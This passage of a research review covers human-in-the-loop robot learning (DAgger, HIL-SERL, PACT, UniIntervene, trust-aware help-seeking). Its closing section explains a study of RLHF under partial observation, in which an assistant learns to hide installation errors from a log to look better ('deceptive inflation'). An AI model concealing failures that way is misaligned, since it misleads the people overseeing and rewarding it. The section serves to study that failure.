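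People can also misjudge whether a robot is learning at all. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them, a robot's gaze and scripted reactions led people to exaggerate their movements or change their timing to help it, although it was not learning. When robots collected all the demonstrations before learning from them, people tended to give repetitive examples, and in one study they also found the work more demanding. Both findings favour methods like SPARC, in which the robot's suggestions show the teacher what it has learned so far. But the school study shows that frequent suggestions can also create work. Similarly, the review found that making the learning process more visible often required more effort from the teacher.

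A teacher's silence is especially hard to interpret. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at different stages of learning and asked how they would help. One robot cleaned a room and the other pushed a box of medication across a table, so neither was a social robot. People suggested praise or criticism, corrections, demonstrations and information about the task, but some said they would deliberately hold back to let the robot work independently or to see whether it had learned. SPARC treats such silence as a sign that an action is acceptable. The running coach's program used a more cautious rule, scoring a suggestion 0 instead of +1 if it went ahead without a response from the instructor.

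## An operator correcting a physical robot during reinforcement learning

The teachers of the food-web robot and the running coach chose from a fixed list of actions. An operator correcting a robot arm instead takes over the controls and steers it, usually with a 3D mouse, until it is out of trouble. Researchers call this an intervention, and operators have used it to help arms learn to insert memory cards, assemble shelves and fold towels. These tasks provide some of the clearest evidence that a person's actions can speed up reinforcement learning, because success is easy to check and the robot can try many times.

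### Why extra demonstrations are not enough

The simplest way to learn from an operator is behaviour cloning, in which the robot learns to predict what the operator did in each recorded situation. But demonstrations mostly show situations that a competent operator gets into. After one small mistake, the robot may face a situation that no demonstration covers, which makes a second mistake more likely.

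*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how quickly these errors can add up. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the robot disagrees with the operator with probability ε in the situations the operator visits. The robot's total cost can then exceed the operator's by as much as T²ε, because the robot has T chances to make its first mistake and that mistake can raise the cost of up to T steps. More demonstrations can reduce ε, but the worst-case excess cost still grows with the square of T.

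Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the operator's advice in situations the robot itself reaches:

1. The operator performs the task, and the robot learns to imitate the recordings.
2. The robot performs the task, and the operator supplies the action they would have taken in each situation it reached.
3. The robot adds these answers to all the earlier data, retrains on the whole set and returns to step 2.
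4. After enough rounds, the designer keeps the policy that did best in a validation test.

Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the operator takes over straight afterwards. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, the extra cost is at most

uTε + a constant,

where ε is now the error rate of the best single policy across all the situations collected.

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the limit for behaviour cloning is 100² × 0.001 = 10. If the operator could undo any mistake while adding only 3 to the total loss, the part of DAgger's limit that depends on errors would be 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3. But if one mistake could ruin the rest of the task, u could be as high as 100, and this part would be 10, the same as the limit for behaviour cloning. Corrections are therefore most valuable when mistakes are reversible, as when an arm can move a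 misaligned memory card back and try again, and less valuable when a mistake does lasting damage, such as bending a pin that the arm can't straighten.

DAgger is awkward to use on a physical robot because the operator has to supply the right action while the robot carries out a different one. A later variant, HG-DAgger, lets the operator take over when the robot is doing badly and learns from what the operator does. Like SPARC, both methods only imitate, so they cannot outperform the operator.

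### Combining takeovers with reward

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a system that uses takeovers for reinforcement learning instead of imitation. The operator first steers the arm for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on these examples gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

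The robot then practises while the operator watches and takes over when necessary. The system stores experience in two buffers. The demonstration buffer holds the demonstrations and the operator's takeovers, and the other holds the robot's own actions and a second copy of the takeovers. Each update draws half its examples from each buffer, so at least half are always human data. If the demonstration buffer held 2,500 steps and the other held 20,000, the system would draw each demonstration step eight times as often as each of the robot's own steps.

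For a recorded action a in state s, followed by reward r and state s′, the learner moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where a′ is an action the current policy would choose in s′. It then adjusts the policy to favour actions with high estimates. The method is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions whoever chose them. The robot can therefore find out how useful the operator's movements are without having to copy them.

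The discount factor γ also rewards speed. If γ is 0.98, a success 50 steps away is worth 0.36 and one 100 steps away is worth 0.13. Imitation does not reward the robot for being faster than its operator.

Luo and colleagues advise operators to intervene often at first and less as the robot improves. They found that operators did best by making specific corrections and otherwise letting the robot explore. They warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because the learner then overestimates how well it is doing.

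After training, the robot succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each of 12 tasks. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for every task except the timing belt, which took 6. The table shows five of the tasks and the average.

| Task | Training (hours) | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, imitation | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
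| Clipping a cable | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Average of all tasks | – | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |

HIL-SERL doubled the imitation robot's average success rate and was 1.8 times faster. The comparison was fair for ten of the tasks, because the imitation robot used HG-DAgger with the same number of episodes and a similar number of corrections. For the other two, flipping an object in a pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, takeovers were impractical, so the imitation robot learned from demonstrations alone. Without those two tasks, its average success rate rises only to 54%.

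The researchers also trained the robot without corrections. With no human data except the reward classifier, it never succeeded at any of the three tasks they tested. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never fitted the dashboard panel, but it flipped the object every time. Corrections were essential for the assembly tasks, where the arm must keep adjusting its movements, but not for the flip, which is mostly one quick motion. HG-DAgger, which learns from corrections without reward, succeeded only 29% and 41% of the time on the assembly tasks.

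*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) compares takeovers more directly with extra demonstrations. Its robot keeps a policy learned from 20 demonstrations and uses reward and takeovers to learn adjustments to it. It did better than imitation policies trained on 100 demonstrations. After ten minutes of training, it also did better on all five tasks than a similar method that had 100 demonstrations and reward but no takeovers. Recording 100 demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes, depending on the task, so the extra 80 took about as long as the 20 to 45 minutes allowed for training.

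### Weaker results in later studies

Later researchers have compared their own methods with HIL-SERL, and it has often done much worse in their experiments. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 58% over five tasks, and *E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 67% over six. In *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), HIL-SERL pressed a bell 98% of the time but succeeded only 36% of the time at pushing a ball and 16% at moving a sandbag. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher average of 81%.

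Part of the difference comes from the tasks. A ball's path depends on friction, and a sandbag changes shape. Mo and colleagues found that robots learned less reliably when success could look different from one attempt to the next. Some studies also allowed less training. *Res-HIL* compared methods after ten minutes, much less time than HIL-SERL needed to learn any of its original tasks. But training time can't explain the whole difference, because Liu and colleagues ran HIL-SERL for an average of 81 minutes, and for 143 minutes on an assembly task where it reached only 10%.

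The operator may matter as much as the algorithm. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the successor to UniIntervene, comes from the same laboratory and was tested on the same model of arm. In both papers HIL-SERL wiped a whiteboard with 85% success, but the operator was in control for 31% of the training steps in the first paper and 63% in the second. Each of these low scores comes from researchers promoting a rival method, and all the papers discussed here except *OHP-RL* and *Res-HIL* share a corresponding author, so the scores are not independent evidence of how well HIL-SERL works.

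### Credit for a mistake that someone else fixed

Liu and colleagues blame the weak results partly on how HIL-SERL assigns credit. Suppose a robot drifts away from a slot, and the operator takes over and completes the insertion 40 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.98, the success can raise the estimated value of drifting by as much as 0.45, even though the operator succeeded despite the drift. The robot then becomes more likely to drift again. This fits the original advice against steering the robot all the way to success, and operators who ignore that advice could make the problem worse.

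Their method, PACT, looks for such mistakes and reduces the credit they receive:

1. Before training, a progress model learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete. It treats a demonstration as 50% complete halfway through, for example.
2. After a successful episode that included a takeover, the system looks for a point before the takeover where estimated progress fell by more than 0.045 within four steps. It marks the steps from there until progress has begun to rise steadily again, or until the operator takes over.
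3. At the moment of takeover, it compares the estimated values of the robot's action and the operator's. If the robot's is higher, the difference is the penalty. Otherwise the penalty is zero.
4. It subtracts the penalty from the learning target of the last marked step, and progressively less from earlier ones, which are less likely to have caused the takeover.
5. It also moves the policy directly towards the operator's action and away from the robot's.

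If the learner assigns a value of 0.50 to the robot's action and 0.42 to the operator's, the penalty is the difference, 0.08. The last marked step loses the full 0.08, the middle one about 0.02 and the first 0.004.

PACT raised average success from 58% to 82.5%, cut the operator's share of the steps from 47% to 32%, and shortened training from 81 minutes to 63. On a block-insertion task, success after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method and 60% without the penalties that correct the credit assignment.

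The penalty is still crude. If the learner already rates the operator's action above the robot's, PACT subtracts nothing, even if the learner overvalues both. On all five tasks, HIL-SERL's estimates were higher than the rewards that followed the marked steps and PACT's were lower, with PACT's error the larger on four. But those rewards include the effect of the operator's rescue, so a lower estimate may be closer to what the robot would have achieved alone.

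### When the operator's correction is poor

Steering a robot arm with a 3D mouse is fairly easy, but controlling a humanoid is much harder. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, describes operators who wore motion-capture equipment and a virtual-reality headset to take over a humanoid's body and hands. Even skilled operators hesitated, pulled back a hand or needed time to adapt to the robot's posture. A policy trained to imitate their corrections with HG-DAgger did worse on both test tasks than one trained only on demonstrations, and it often copied the operators' hesitation. Corrections are therefore not automatically better than demonstrations, even when they are given in the right situations.

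ROVE separates each takeover into a period of adaptation and a period of recovery. The robot loses 1 point for nearly every step and 500 points when it fails or an adaptation period ends. The 500-point penalty gives the fumbling before a recovery a low value without lowering the value of the recovery itself. The method also makes its value estimates optimistic, so that they reflect the better recoveries in the data instead of the average one. The robot learns to favour actions that improve on the estimated value of its situation. Over three rounds of practice and correction, its success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster.

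OHP-RL treats a correction as evidence that the operator's action was better than the robot's, without assuming that it was the best possible. It moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one. The strength of this pull has a target of

1 / (1 + e^−[Q(operator's action) − Q(robot's action)]),

so the pull weakens as the robot's own actions improve. A second rule pushes the strength towards zero in situations the robot handles alone. OHP-RL succeeded at 70% of attempts with the ball and 68% with the sandbag, well above HIL-SERL's 36% and 16%.

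The formula may matter less than the second rule. When Mo and colleagues replaced the formula's target with a constant 0.5, the robot still pressed the bell every time, though it took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. When they fixed the strength at 0.5 everywhere, success fell to 76%.

They also tested vaguer help on the sandbag task by having the operator move the arm away from danger instead of towards the goal. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, compared with a drop from 66% to 30% for a method that imitates corrections more closely. This is useful evidence for settings where a person can see that something is wrong but doesn't know the ideal response.

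*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) learns which actions are close to those people have taken in a given situation, and places a "fence" around them. Inside the fence, the robot can choose the action with the highest value, with no penalty for departing from the human example. Outside it, the method lowers an action's value according to its distance from a reference action learned from successful human behaviour. On five tasks, the robot reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, and its final success rates were between 91.7% and 100%. The fence saves time by ruling out much of the possible behaviour, but it would also discourage a good solution that no operator had come close to.

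### Who decides when the robot needs help

In HIL-SERL, the operator decides when to step in. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) calls this "human-gated" help and contrasts it with "robot-gated" help, in which the robot asks for it.

An operator can notice problems that the robot cannot detect, but must watch the whole time, which makes it hard to supervise several robots. The operator's trust in the robot also affects when they step in. A robot that asks for help could free its operator for other work, but it will not ask if it does not detect that it is in trouble. The operator might also need time to understand the situation when the request comes, and the humanoid study shows that a takeover can be clumsy even when the operator has been watching.

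Muraleedharan and J H's method, SPARQ, gives the robot a limited budget of requests. It asks for help when its progress gets worse by more than a set amount, or when it hasn't improved for a set number of steps. After each request, it must wait before asking again. They tested it on a simulated arm picking up a cube, with a program standing in for the operator:

| When the robot asked | Success | Share of the help budget used |
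|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ used half as much help as asking constantly, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task, in which the robot observed only the cube's position and help was useful almost anywhere. The experiment shows that a robot can learn with less help, but not that it can tell when help would be most useful.

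UniIntervene detects a lack of progress on a physical robot and has a program attempt the correction before the operator needs to. At each step it estimates a value V for the robot's situation, which approaches 1 as the task nears completion. It then calculates a risk,

R = (1 − V) × Σ gⁱ × (expected rise in V − actual rise in V i steps ago),

where the sum runs over recent steps and g, a number below 1, gives older steps less weight. Suppose V should rise by 0.02 per step, but over the last three steps it changed by 0, 0 and then −0.01. The shortfalls are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. With g = 0.9, their weighted sum is about 0.064. If V is 0.4, the risk is 0.6 × 0.064 ≈ 0.039, but if V is 0.9, it is only 0.006. The system therefore reacts more strongly to a stall early in the task than to one near the end. Because it looks at several steps, it can also tolerate a brief loss of value while the arm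 adjusts its grip.

A network learns to predict this risk. When the predicted risk is high, the system searches its memory for the most similar earlier difficulty and finds a good state that the robot reached later in that attempt. A second policy, trained to imitate past recoveries, then steers the arm towards that state. The operator can still step in if this fails.

Over five tasks, UniIntervene cut the operator's share of the steps by 57%, from 34.3% to 14.6%. In an hour of robot movement, that would reduce the time spent steering from about 21 minutes to 9. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, which Deng and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 8.6%, but this gain comes from only 20 test attempts per task and could be due to chance. In later experiments by Lin and colleagues, which kept three of the tasks and replaced two, UniIntervene and HIL-SERL both averaged 83.7% success.

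The successor, UniIntervene++, learns during training which of three controllers should act. One is the robot's own policy, another steers the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and the third runs a program of movements written for the task. Using either of the last two reduces the system's reward. The system also regularly makes the robot act alone for a while, and lengthens these periods when the robot does well. Without these periods, the system might keep relying on help that the robot no longer needs.

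UniIntervene++ averaged 89.7% success, with the operator in control for 0.77% of the steps. In the same tests, the lowest share for an earlier method was 14.3%, for AutoSERL, which succeeded 73.7% of the time. But much of the operator's work has moved to the engineer, who has to write a program that can already do parts of the task. Someone must also still be ready to take over for safety, so the time spent watching the robot may have fallen much less than the time spent steering it.

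These experiments don't settle whether the person or the robot should decide when help is needed. SPARQ compared only different rules for a robot that asks for help, and UniIntervene changed both who noticed the problem and who fixed it.

Another way to save effort is to learn more from the corrections people have already given. E2HiL estimates how much each recorded action would change the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied the robot's actions are. A sharp fall in entropy may make the robot stop trying alternatives too soon, while an example with almost no effect on entropy teaches it little. When updating the policy, E2HiL ignores the 5% of examples with the smallest estimated effect and the 10% with the largest.

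This raised HIL-SERL's average success from 66.7% to 84.2% over six tasks and reduced the operator's share of the steps from 59.4% to 50.0%. Ignoring the same number of examples at random did not help as much. Most of the ignored examples were human corrections. In a cube-touching task, corrections had about 50 times as much estimated effect on entropy as the robot's own actions, which makes them powerful but more likely to change the policy too much.

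### Objects and partners

Success in these studies depended on objects rather than on a partner's goals, understanding or trust. Even the handover in HIL-SERL was between two robot arms. The studies show that human actions can greatly reduce the data a robot needs to learn physical tasks, but they didn't test whether this holds when the outcome depends on a partner's hidden mental state.

A camera can usually show whether a memory card is in its slot, so a classifier trained on a few minutes of examples can supply the reward, but a tutor has no such signal. Even in the physical tasks, the robots didn't have perfect information. Mo and colleagues describe their problem as a POMDP, but then treat the camera images and the arm's sensor readings as the complete state. This may be reasonable for a sandbag, whose shape is mostly visible, but it would be a much stronger assumption for a child.

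Physical tasks are also easy to repeat. An operator or a program can put the memory card back near its starting position, and 90 minutes of training allows hundreds of attempts of a few seconds each. The food-web robot had only 25 training sessions, each with a different child, and nobody could return a child to the state they were in before a badly timed hint.

DAgger's advantage over behaviour cloning depends on the teacher being able to easily undo a mistake. A teacher may be able to repair a confusing hint with a better explanation, but if a mistake makes the child lose trust in the robot, it could affect the rest of the session, even if every later action is right.

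## When the teacher and the robot see different things

A teacher can often tell from a child's face that the child is confused, even when the robot's sensors cannot detect it. The teacher's actions then carry information about the child's mind. Copying a good teacher helps with partial observability only as far as the robot can work out from its own observations what the teacher saw, and a robot that copies recordings can do worse than one that does nothing.

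### A hint always follows a hint

Suppose half the children are confused, and each child stays in the same state for a whole ten-step session, whatever the tutor does. The teacher gives the confused children a hint at every step and waits at every step with the others. In the recordings, the teacher's action after the first step is therefore always the same as the one before. A robot that learns to predict the teacher's next action from the history will learn this rule, because it is never wrong.

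The rule fails once the robot acts alone. At the first step it has no history, so it gives a hint half the time. When it does, the hint enters its history and it keeps giving hints until the session ends. If the original rewards apply at every step, the teacher averages 20 points per session and the robot averages −5. A robot that never gave hints would score 0. The robot could have used the child's pauses to correct itself, but during training the previous action perfectly predicted the teacher's next one, so the robot could match the teacher's actions without learning what pauses mean.

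Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error self-delusion, because the learner treats its own action as evidence about the world. The correct belief after a series of actions and observations is proportional to

P(state) × Π P(observation | state, action),

while the deluded learner uses

P(state) × Π P(action | state) × P(observation | state, action).

The extra factor belongs there when the teacher chose the action, because the teacher had seen the child's face, but not when the robot chose it without that information.

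The same thing happens with a less perfect teacher. Suppose the teacher makes the right choice 90% of the time at each step. The robot gives a hint at random, and the child answers quickly, which confused children do with probability 0.2 and the others with probability 0.7. The correct belief that the child is confused is 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. A robot that counts its own hint as evidence gets

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.72.

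After a second hint and a second quick answer, the robot's belief that the child is not following the lesson rises to 0.87, even though the child appears to be following it.

Ortega and colleagues illustrated this with a learner choosing repeatedly among five options. The best option paid off 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert that the learner imitated picked the best option 60% of the time. In two of the three runs where the learner counted its own choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong option. In all three runs where it didn't count them, it was choosing the best option most of the time by the end of 20 rounds.

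### Labels for the robot's own sessions

The error disappears if the robot chooses the actions during training while the teacher labels each step with the action they would have taken, as in DAgger. When the robot gives a random hint to a child who is following, the teacher's label is "wait". The label can then be predicted from the child's pauses but no longer from the robot's last action. After one long pause, 73% of the children are confused, so 73% of the labels are "hint". The robot can therefore learn the correct belief from the labels, and a designer doesn't have to specify how often confused children pause.

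The problem that DAgger was designed to solve shrinks as the robot gets better at predicting the teacher, but Ortega and colleagues point out that self-delusion remains no matter how much data the robot has or how flexible its model is. A designer also can't reconstruct the missing labels from recordings, because once the robot picks a different action from the one in a recording, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Another recording that begins with the robot's action may come from a child in a different state. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden factor.

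Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied when each kind of training lets a learner catch up with a better-informed expert. They used a similar five-option task in which the learner gets noisy feedback on whether its choice was right. They varied the noise and the expert's error rate, and checked the learner after 2,000 steps. The learner matched the expert whenever it trained on its own choices and the feedback contained any information. When it trained on recordings, a slight change in the noise or the expert's error rate could make it go from succeeding to failing. When it failed, it repeated its first random choice indefinitely and was right only 20% of the time.

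Oddly, recordings of a worse expert worked over a wider range of noise levels. The tutor example shows why this can happen. If the teacher is right only 60% of the time, the robot's own hint counts for much less. After a hint and a quick answer, the robot's belief falls from 0.5 to 0.30, so it can still notice its mistake.

Swamy and colleagues also prove a limit on the long-run difference between the learner's average reward per step and the expert's. For training on the learner's own actions, the limit is

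uε,

where u is the cost of a quickly corrected mistake, as in DAgger's limit, and ε measures how far the learner's choices still differ from the expert's after a long time. If the learner eventually matches the expert, the limit is zero. For recordings, the limit is the sum of all the errors from the first step onwards, and in some problems the learner really does pay for its early errors indefinitely.

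The theorem assumes that the hidden information stays fixed during an episode. The learner can also catch up only if its observations eventually reveal what it needs to know. Early mistakes don't affect the long-run average, so this measure suits a robot that runs for thousands of steps but not a tutor with ten steps per child. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the theory to hidden information that changes during an episode.

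Swamy and colleagues then tested two simulated running robots. The expert, a trained program, knew the target speed. One learner observed only whether it was running too fast or too slowly, and the other saw the target only after 200 steps. Giving the learners a five-step history made them perform worse when they copied recordings. With DAgger, the history did not hurt performance and eventually helped them match the expert's actions more closely.

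### What the labels leave out

Labels can teach the robot to use its observations correctly but can't give it more of them. In the tutor example, a teacher who sees the confusion earns 2 points per step. A robot that has seen one response from the child can average 0.7 by giving a hint after a long pause. After three responses, it can average 1.14 by giving a hint if at least two were long pauses.

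The labels also leave out the penalty for being wrong. A hint gains points on average only when the robot's belief that the child is confused exceeds 0.6. At a belief of 0.55, most of the teacher's labels are "hint", but giving one loses 0.5 points on average. The teacher knew which children were confused and so never had to weigh this risk.

For the same reason, the robot won't learn to ask "Which step are you on?" The teacher can already see the answer and has no reason to ask, so the question never appears in the labels. *To Distill or Decide?* notes that this failure to teach information-gathering is well documented, and examines when copying a better-informed expert still works.

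That study used simulated walking robots. In a simulator, engineers can train an expert program with privileged information, which the learner won't have in use, such as the robot's exact position and speed. They then train a second program to imitate the expert from camera images alone. When the robots moved predictably, imitation with DAgger gave the best final performance on all three tasks and learned faster than reinforcement learning from images. As the researchers added random noise to the motors, reinforcement learning began to outperform imitation.

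The paper's theory suggests why. If the hidden state changes predictably, each observation adds to what the learner knows, and it can soon tell what the expert would do. If the state changes at random, old observations lose their value and the learner keeps misjudging the state. A learner that imitates then keeps trying to match choices that depend on information it doesn't have, whereas one that uses reinforcement learning looks for the best choice given its uncertainty. A tutor trained by imitation would therefore handle a student's lasting confusion better than passing moods.

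A less finely tuned expert can be easier to imitate. At a fixed level of motor noise, imitation worked better when the expert had trained with more noise than that. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid robot and slight for the dog. Such an expert tends to act similarly in similar situations, so confusing those situations hurts the learner less.

Another approach is to hide information from the teacher. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people demonstrate two maze games while seeing only their immediate surroundings, and steer a robot arm to insert pegs without seeing the shape of the hole. The people had to explore, and the learner copied their exploration. In both settings, it did significantly better on new mazes or shapes than a learner trained on demonstrations by people who could see everything.

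Their theorem includes an error term proportional to √(I/m), where I is the amount of information about the task that the demonstrator uses and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Cutting I to a quarter reduces this term as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. The learner in these experiments could see the whole maze and the hole, so the study concerns new tasks rather than missing sensors. The idea could still apply to the tutor, because a teacher who could see only what the robot sees would have a reason to ask the child questions, which the robot could copy. However, the children in those sessions would get worse teaching, and the theorem adds a further error if the blindfolded demonstrator can't do the task as well.

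Researchers have recently found the same problem in language models, where the teacher may be a copy of the model that has seen the solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review, concludes that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will have when deployed, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorize it. It cites a relative loss of up to 17% in models that reason before answering. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains teacher and student together in one model and encourages the teacher to prefer successful behaviour already familiar to the student. *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* (2026) matches the teacher's feedback to what a search program has found so far. Both methods try to stop the teacher from demanding actions that the student lacks the information to choose.

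### Asking when the expected loss is high

Labelling every step takes a lot of a teacher's time. Doshi, Pineau and Roy (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning with Limited Reinforcement*, let the learner ask for the right action only when it risks a costly mistake. The learner doesn't know the correct POMDP, so it keeps a sample of possible ones, each with a weight for how plausible it is. It then works as follows:

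1. For each possible action, it calculates how much worse that action is than the best one according to each model, and averages these losses using the weights.
2. It picks the action with the smallest expected loss.
3. If even that loss is greater than the cost of a question, it asks the expert, "I think this is the best action. Should I do it?" If the answer is no, it proposes the next best.
4. It reduces the weight of any model that would have chosen a different action from the expert's.

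Suppose a tutor gives weight 0.6 to a model in which a hint is worth 3 points more than waiting, and weight 0.4 to one in which it is worth 4 points less. The expected loss is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for a hint and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for waiting. The tutor asks a question if asking loses 1 point, but gives the hint if asking loses 2.

The learner can also infer something about the rewards from an answer, because the expert's action must be worth more than the alternatives. It can therefore work out what people want without anyone scoring its behaviour.

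In tests on standard small problems, with a program as the expert, the average shortfall from the best possible reward was:

| Problem | Learning with questions | Learning without questions | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger (2 hidden states) | 33.3 | 50.7 | 46.5 |
| Shuttle (8 hidden states) | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Grid world (26 hidden states) | 21.4 | 102 | 33.1 |
| Hallway (57 hidden states) | 0.08 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

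Asking questions helped on every problem, although the comparison favoured the learner that asked them. None of the learners received rewards, so only that learner could find out what the task rewarded. It also got the expert's help with the hardest decisions. On the hallway problem, it was still asking at nearly every step after 50 attempts, until the researchers told it which positions it could reach from each place.

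Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012) improved the method in a journal article also called *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement*. They proved that the learner asks only a finite number of questions, because each answer rules out at least one model or a group of similar models. The number of questions generally fell during training, but learning the rewards from answers alone started to become impractical for problems larger than 26 states and five actions.

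The method avoids the problems of the better-informed teacher by assuming an expert who gives the best action for the learner's current belief, not for the true state. This expert knows the correct model and the learner's history of actions and observations, and might well answer, "Ask the child which step they are on." A real teacher who can see the child's face would probably say "wait" or "give a hint". If the robot had seen two long pauses and the teacher said "wait" because the child looked absorbed, the robot might wrongly infer that hints don't help confused children. The robot would have to ask clearly for the best action given what it has seen, and people may find that question hard to answer.

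### A supervisor whose trust varies

The teacher's mental state is also hidden from the robot. An operator who takes over from a robot may have seen a mistake coming, or may not trust it. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) models a supervisor's trust as the hidden state of a POMDP and uses it to decide when a robot should ask for help.

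In their simulated task, a robot collected objects from grocery shelves. For each object, it could try alone or ask the supervisor to steer the arm, and the supervisor could interrupt an attempt. The team earned 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, 1 if it asked for help and 0 if the supervisor interrupted, and lost 4 if the robot failed. The robot succeeded 97% of the time without obstacles and 75% of the time with them.

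In the first experiment, 39 students each completed 71 trials. The researchers discarded data from six who didn't pay attention or follow instructions. In the fitted model, supervisors with high trust let the robot continue with 94% of the obstructed objects, while those with low trust let it continue with only 43%. Supervisors with low trust were therefore more than nine times as likely to interrupt, although the robot was equally capable. A robot that treated every interruption as a correction would learn from these people to avoid a task it usually did well.

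Under the planner's policy, the robot never asks for help with unobstructed objects, and it asks for help with obstructed ones unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73. The immediate rewards explain nearly all of this. An uninterrupted attempt is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, and asking is worth 1, so trying alone has the higher expected reward only if the supervisor is more than 80% likely to allow it. In the model, the supervisor's chance of allowing it reaches 80% when the probability of high trust is 0.73.

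Mangalindan and colleagues also suggest that asking for help with a difficult object can repair trust. They estimate that it turns low trust into high trust 13% of the time, but the standard error is 17 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. The model's estimates for low trust are generally uncertain because the participants mostly trusted the robot.

Twenty new people worked with this robot and with one that ignored trust and never asked for help. After the researchers excluded two participants, the median score was 84 with the trust-based robot and 69 with the other, a statistically significant difference. Participants also reported more trust in the first robot. But even a robot that nobody interrupted would average about 81 points over these 40 trials at the success rates from the first experiment, so some of the advantage was probably luck. At those rates, a robot that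 asked for help with every obstructed object, a rule the researchers didn't test, would average about 76 without estimating trust.

### When people see less than the system they judge

The mismatch can also go the other way, when people who give feedback to an AI system see only part of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces in this case.

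Let G be the true value of an episode to the person, and G_obs the value the person would estimate from what they observed. The overestimation error is G_obs − G when the episode looks better than it was, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is G − G_obs when it looks worse than it was, and zero otherwise. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures, relative to a reference policy such as the truly best one:

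- Deceptive inflation means that the average overestimation error is higher and the policy looks better to people.
- Overjustification means that the average underestimation error is lower but the policy's true value is also lower.

The first definition concerns the effect on people's beliefs and does not require any intention to deceive.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the person sees only a log. The assistant can skip a difficult installation, try it openly, or try it while hiding any error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 5, skipping is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6. Trying openly is best, averaging 0.5, while hiding errors averages −0.5.

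An empty log could mean that the assistant skipped the installation or that it hid a failure. If the person thinks the probability of a hidden failure is only 0.1, an empty log looks worth −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.2 on average, so RLHF will teach the assistant to hide them, which is called deceptive inflation. With these numbers, attempting the installation with errors visible looks better only if the person thinks an empty log is more than two-thirds likely to conceal a failure.

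Too much suspicion can lead to overjustification. In one example, a successful installation normally leaves the log empty, but the person assumes that an empty log means the assistant skipped the work. The assistant then learns to produce long logs that the person doesn't want to read.

The main theorem compares an optimal policy that doesn't look best with a suboptimal policy that does, and shows that the suboptimal one must have at least one of the two failures. How good a policy looks minus how good it is equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. This difference is larger for the suboptimal policy, because it looks better than the optimal one but is worse. So either its overestimation is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation is lower, which is overjustification.

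The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation, and that the system sees the whole state. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and training that finds the policy that looks best. People are assumed to choose between episodes by estimating the value of each, with some random error, without knowing which policy produced what they saw. If they knew the policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects, their estimates would be right on average and the problem would disappear.

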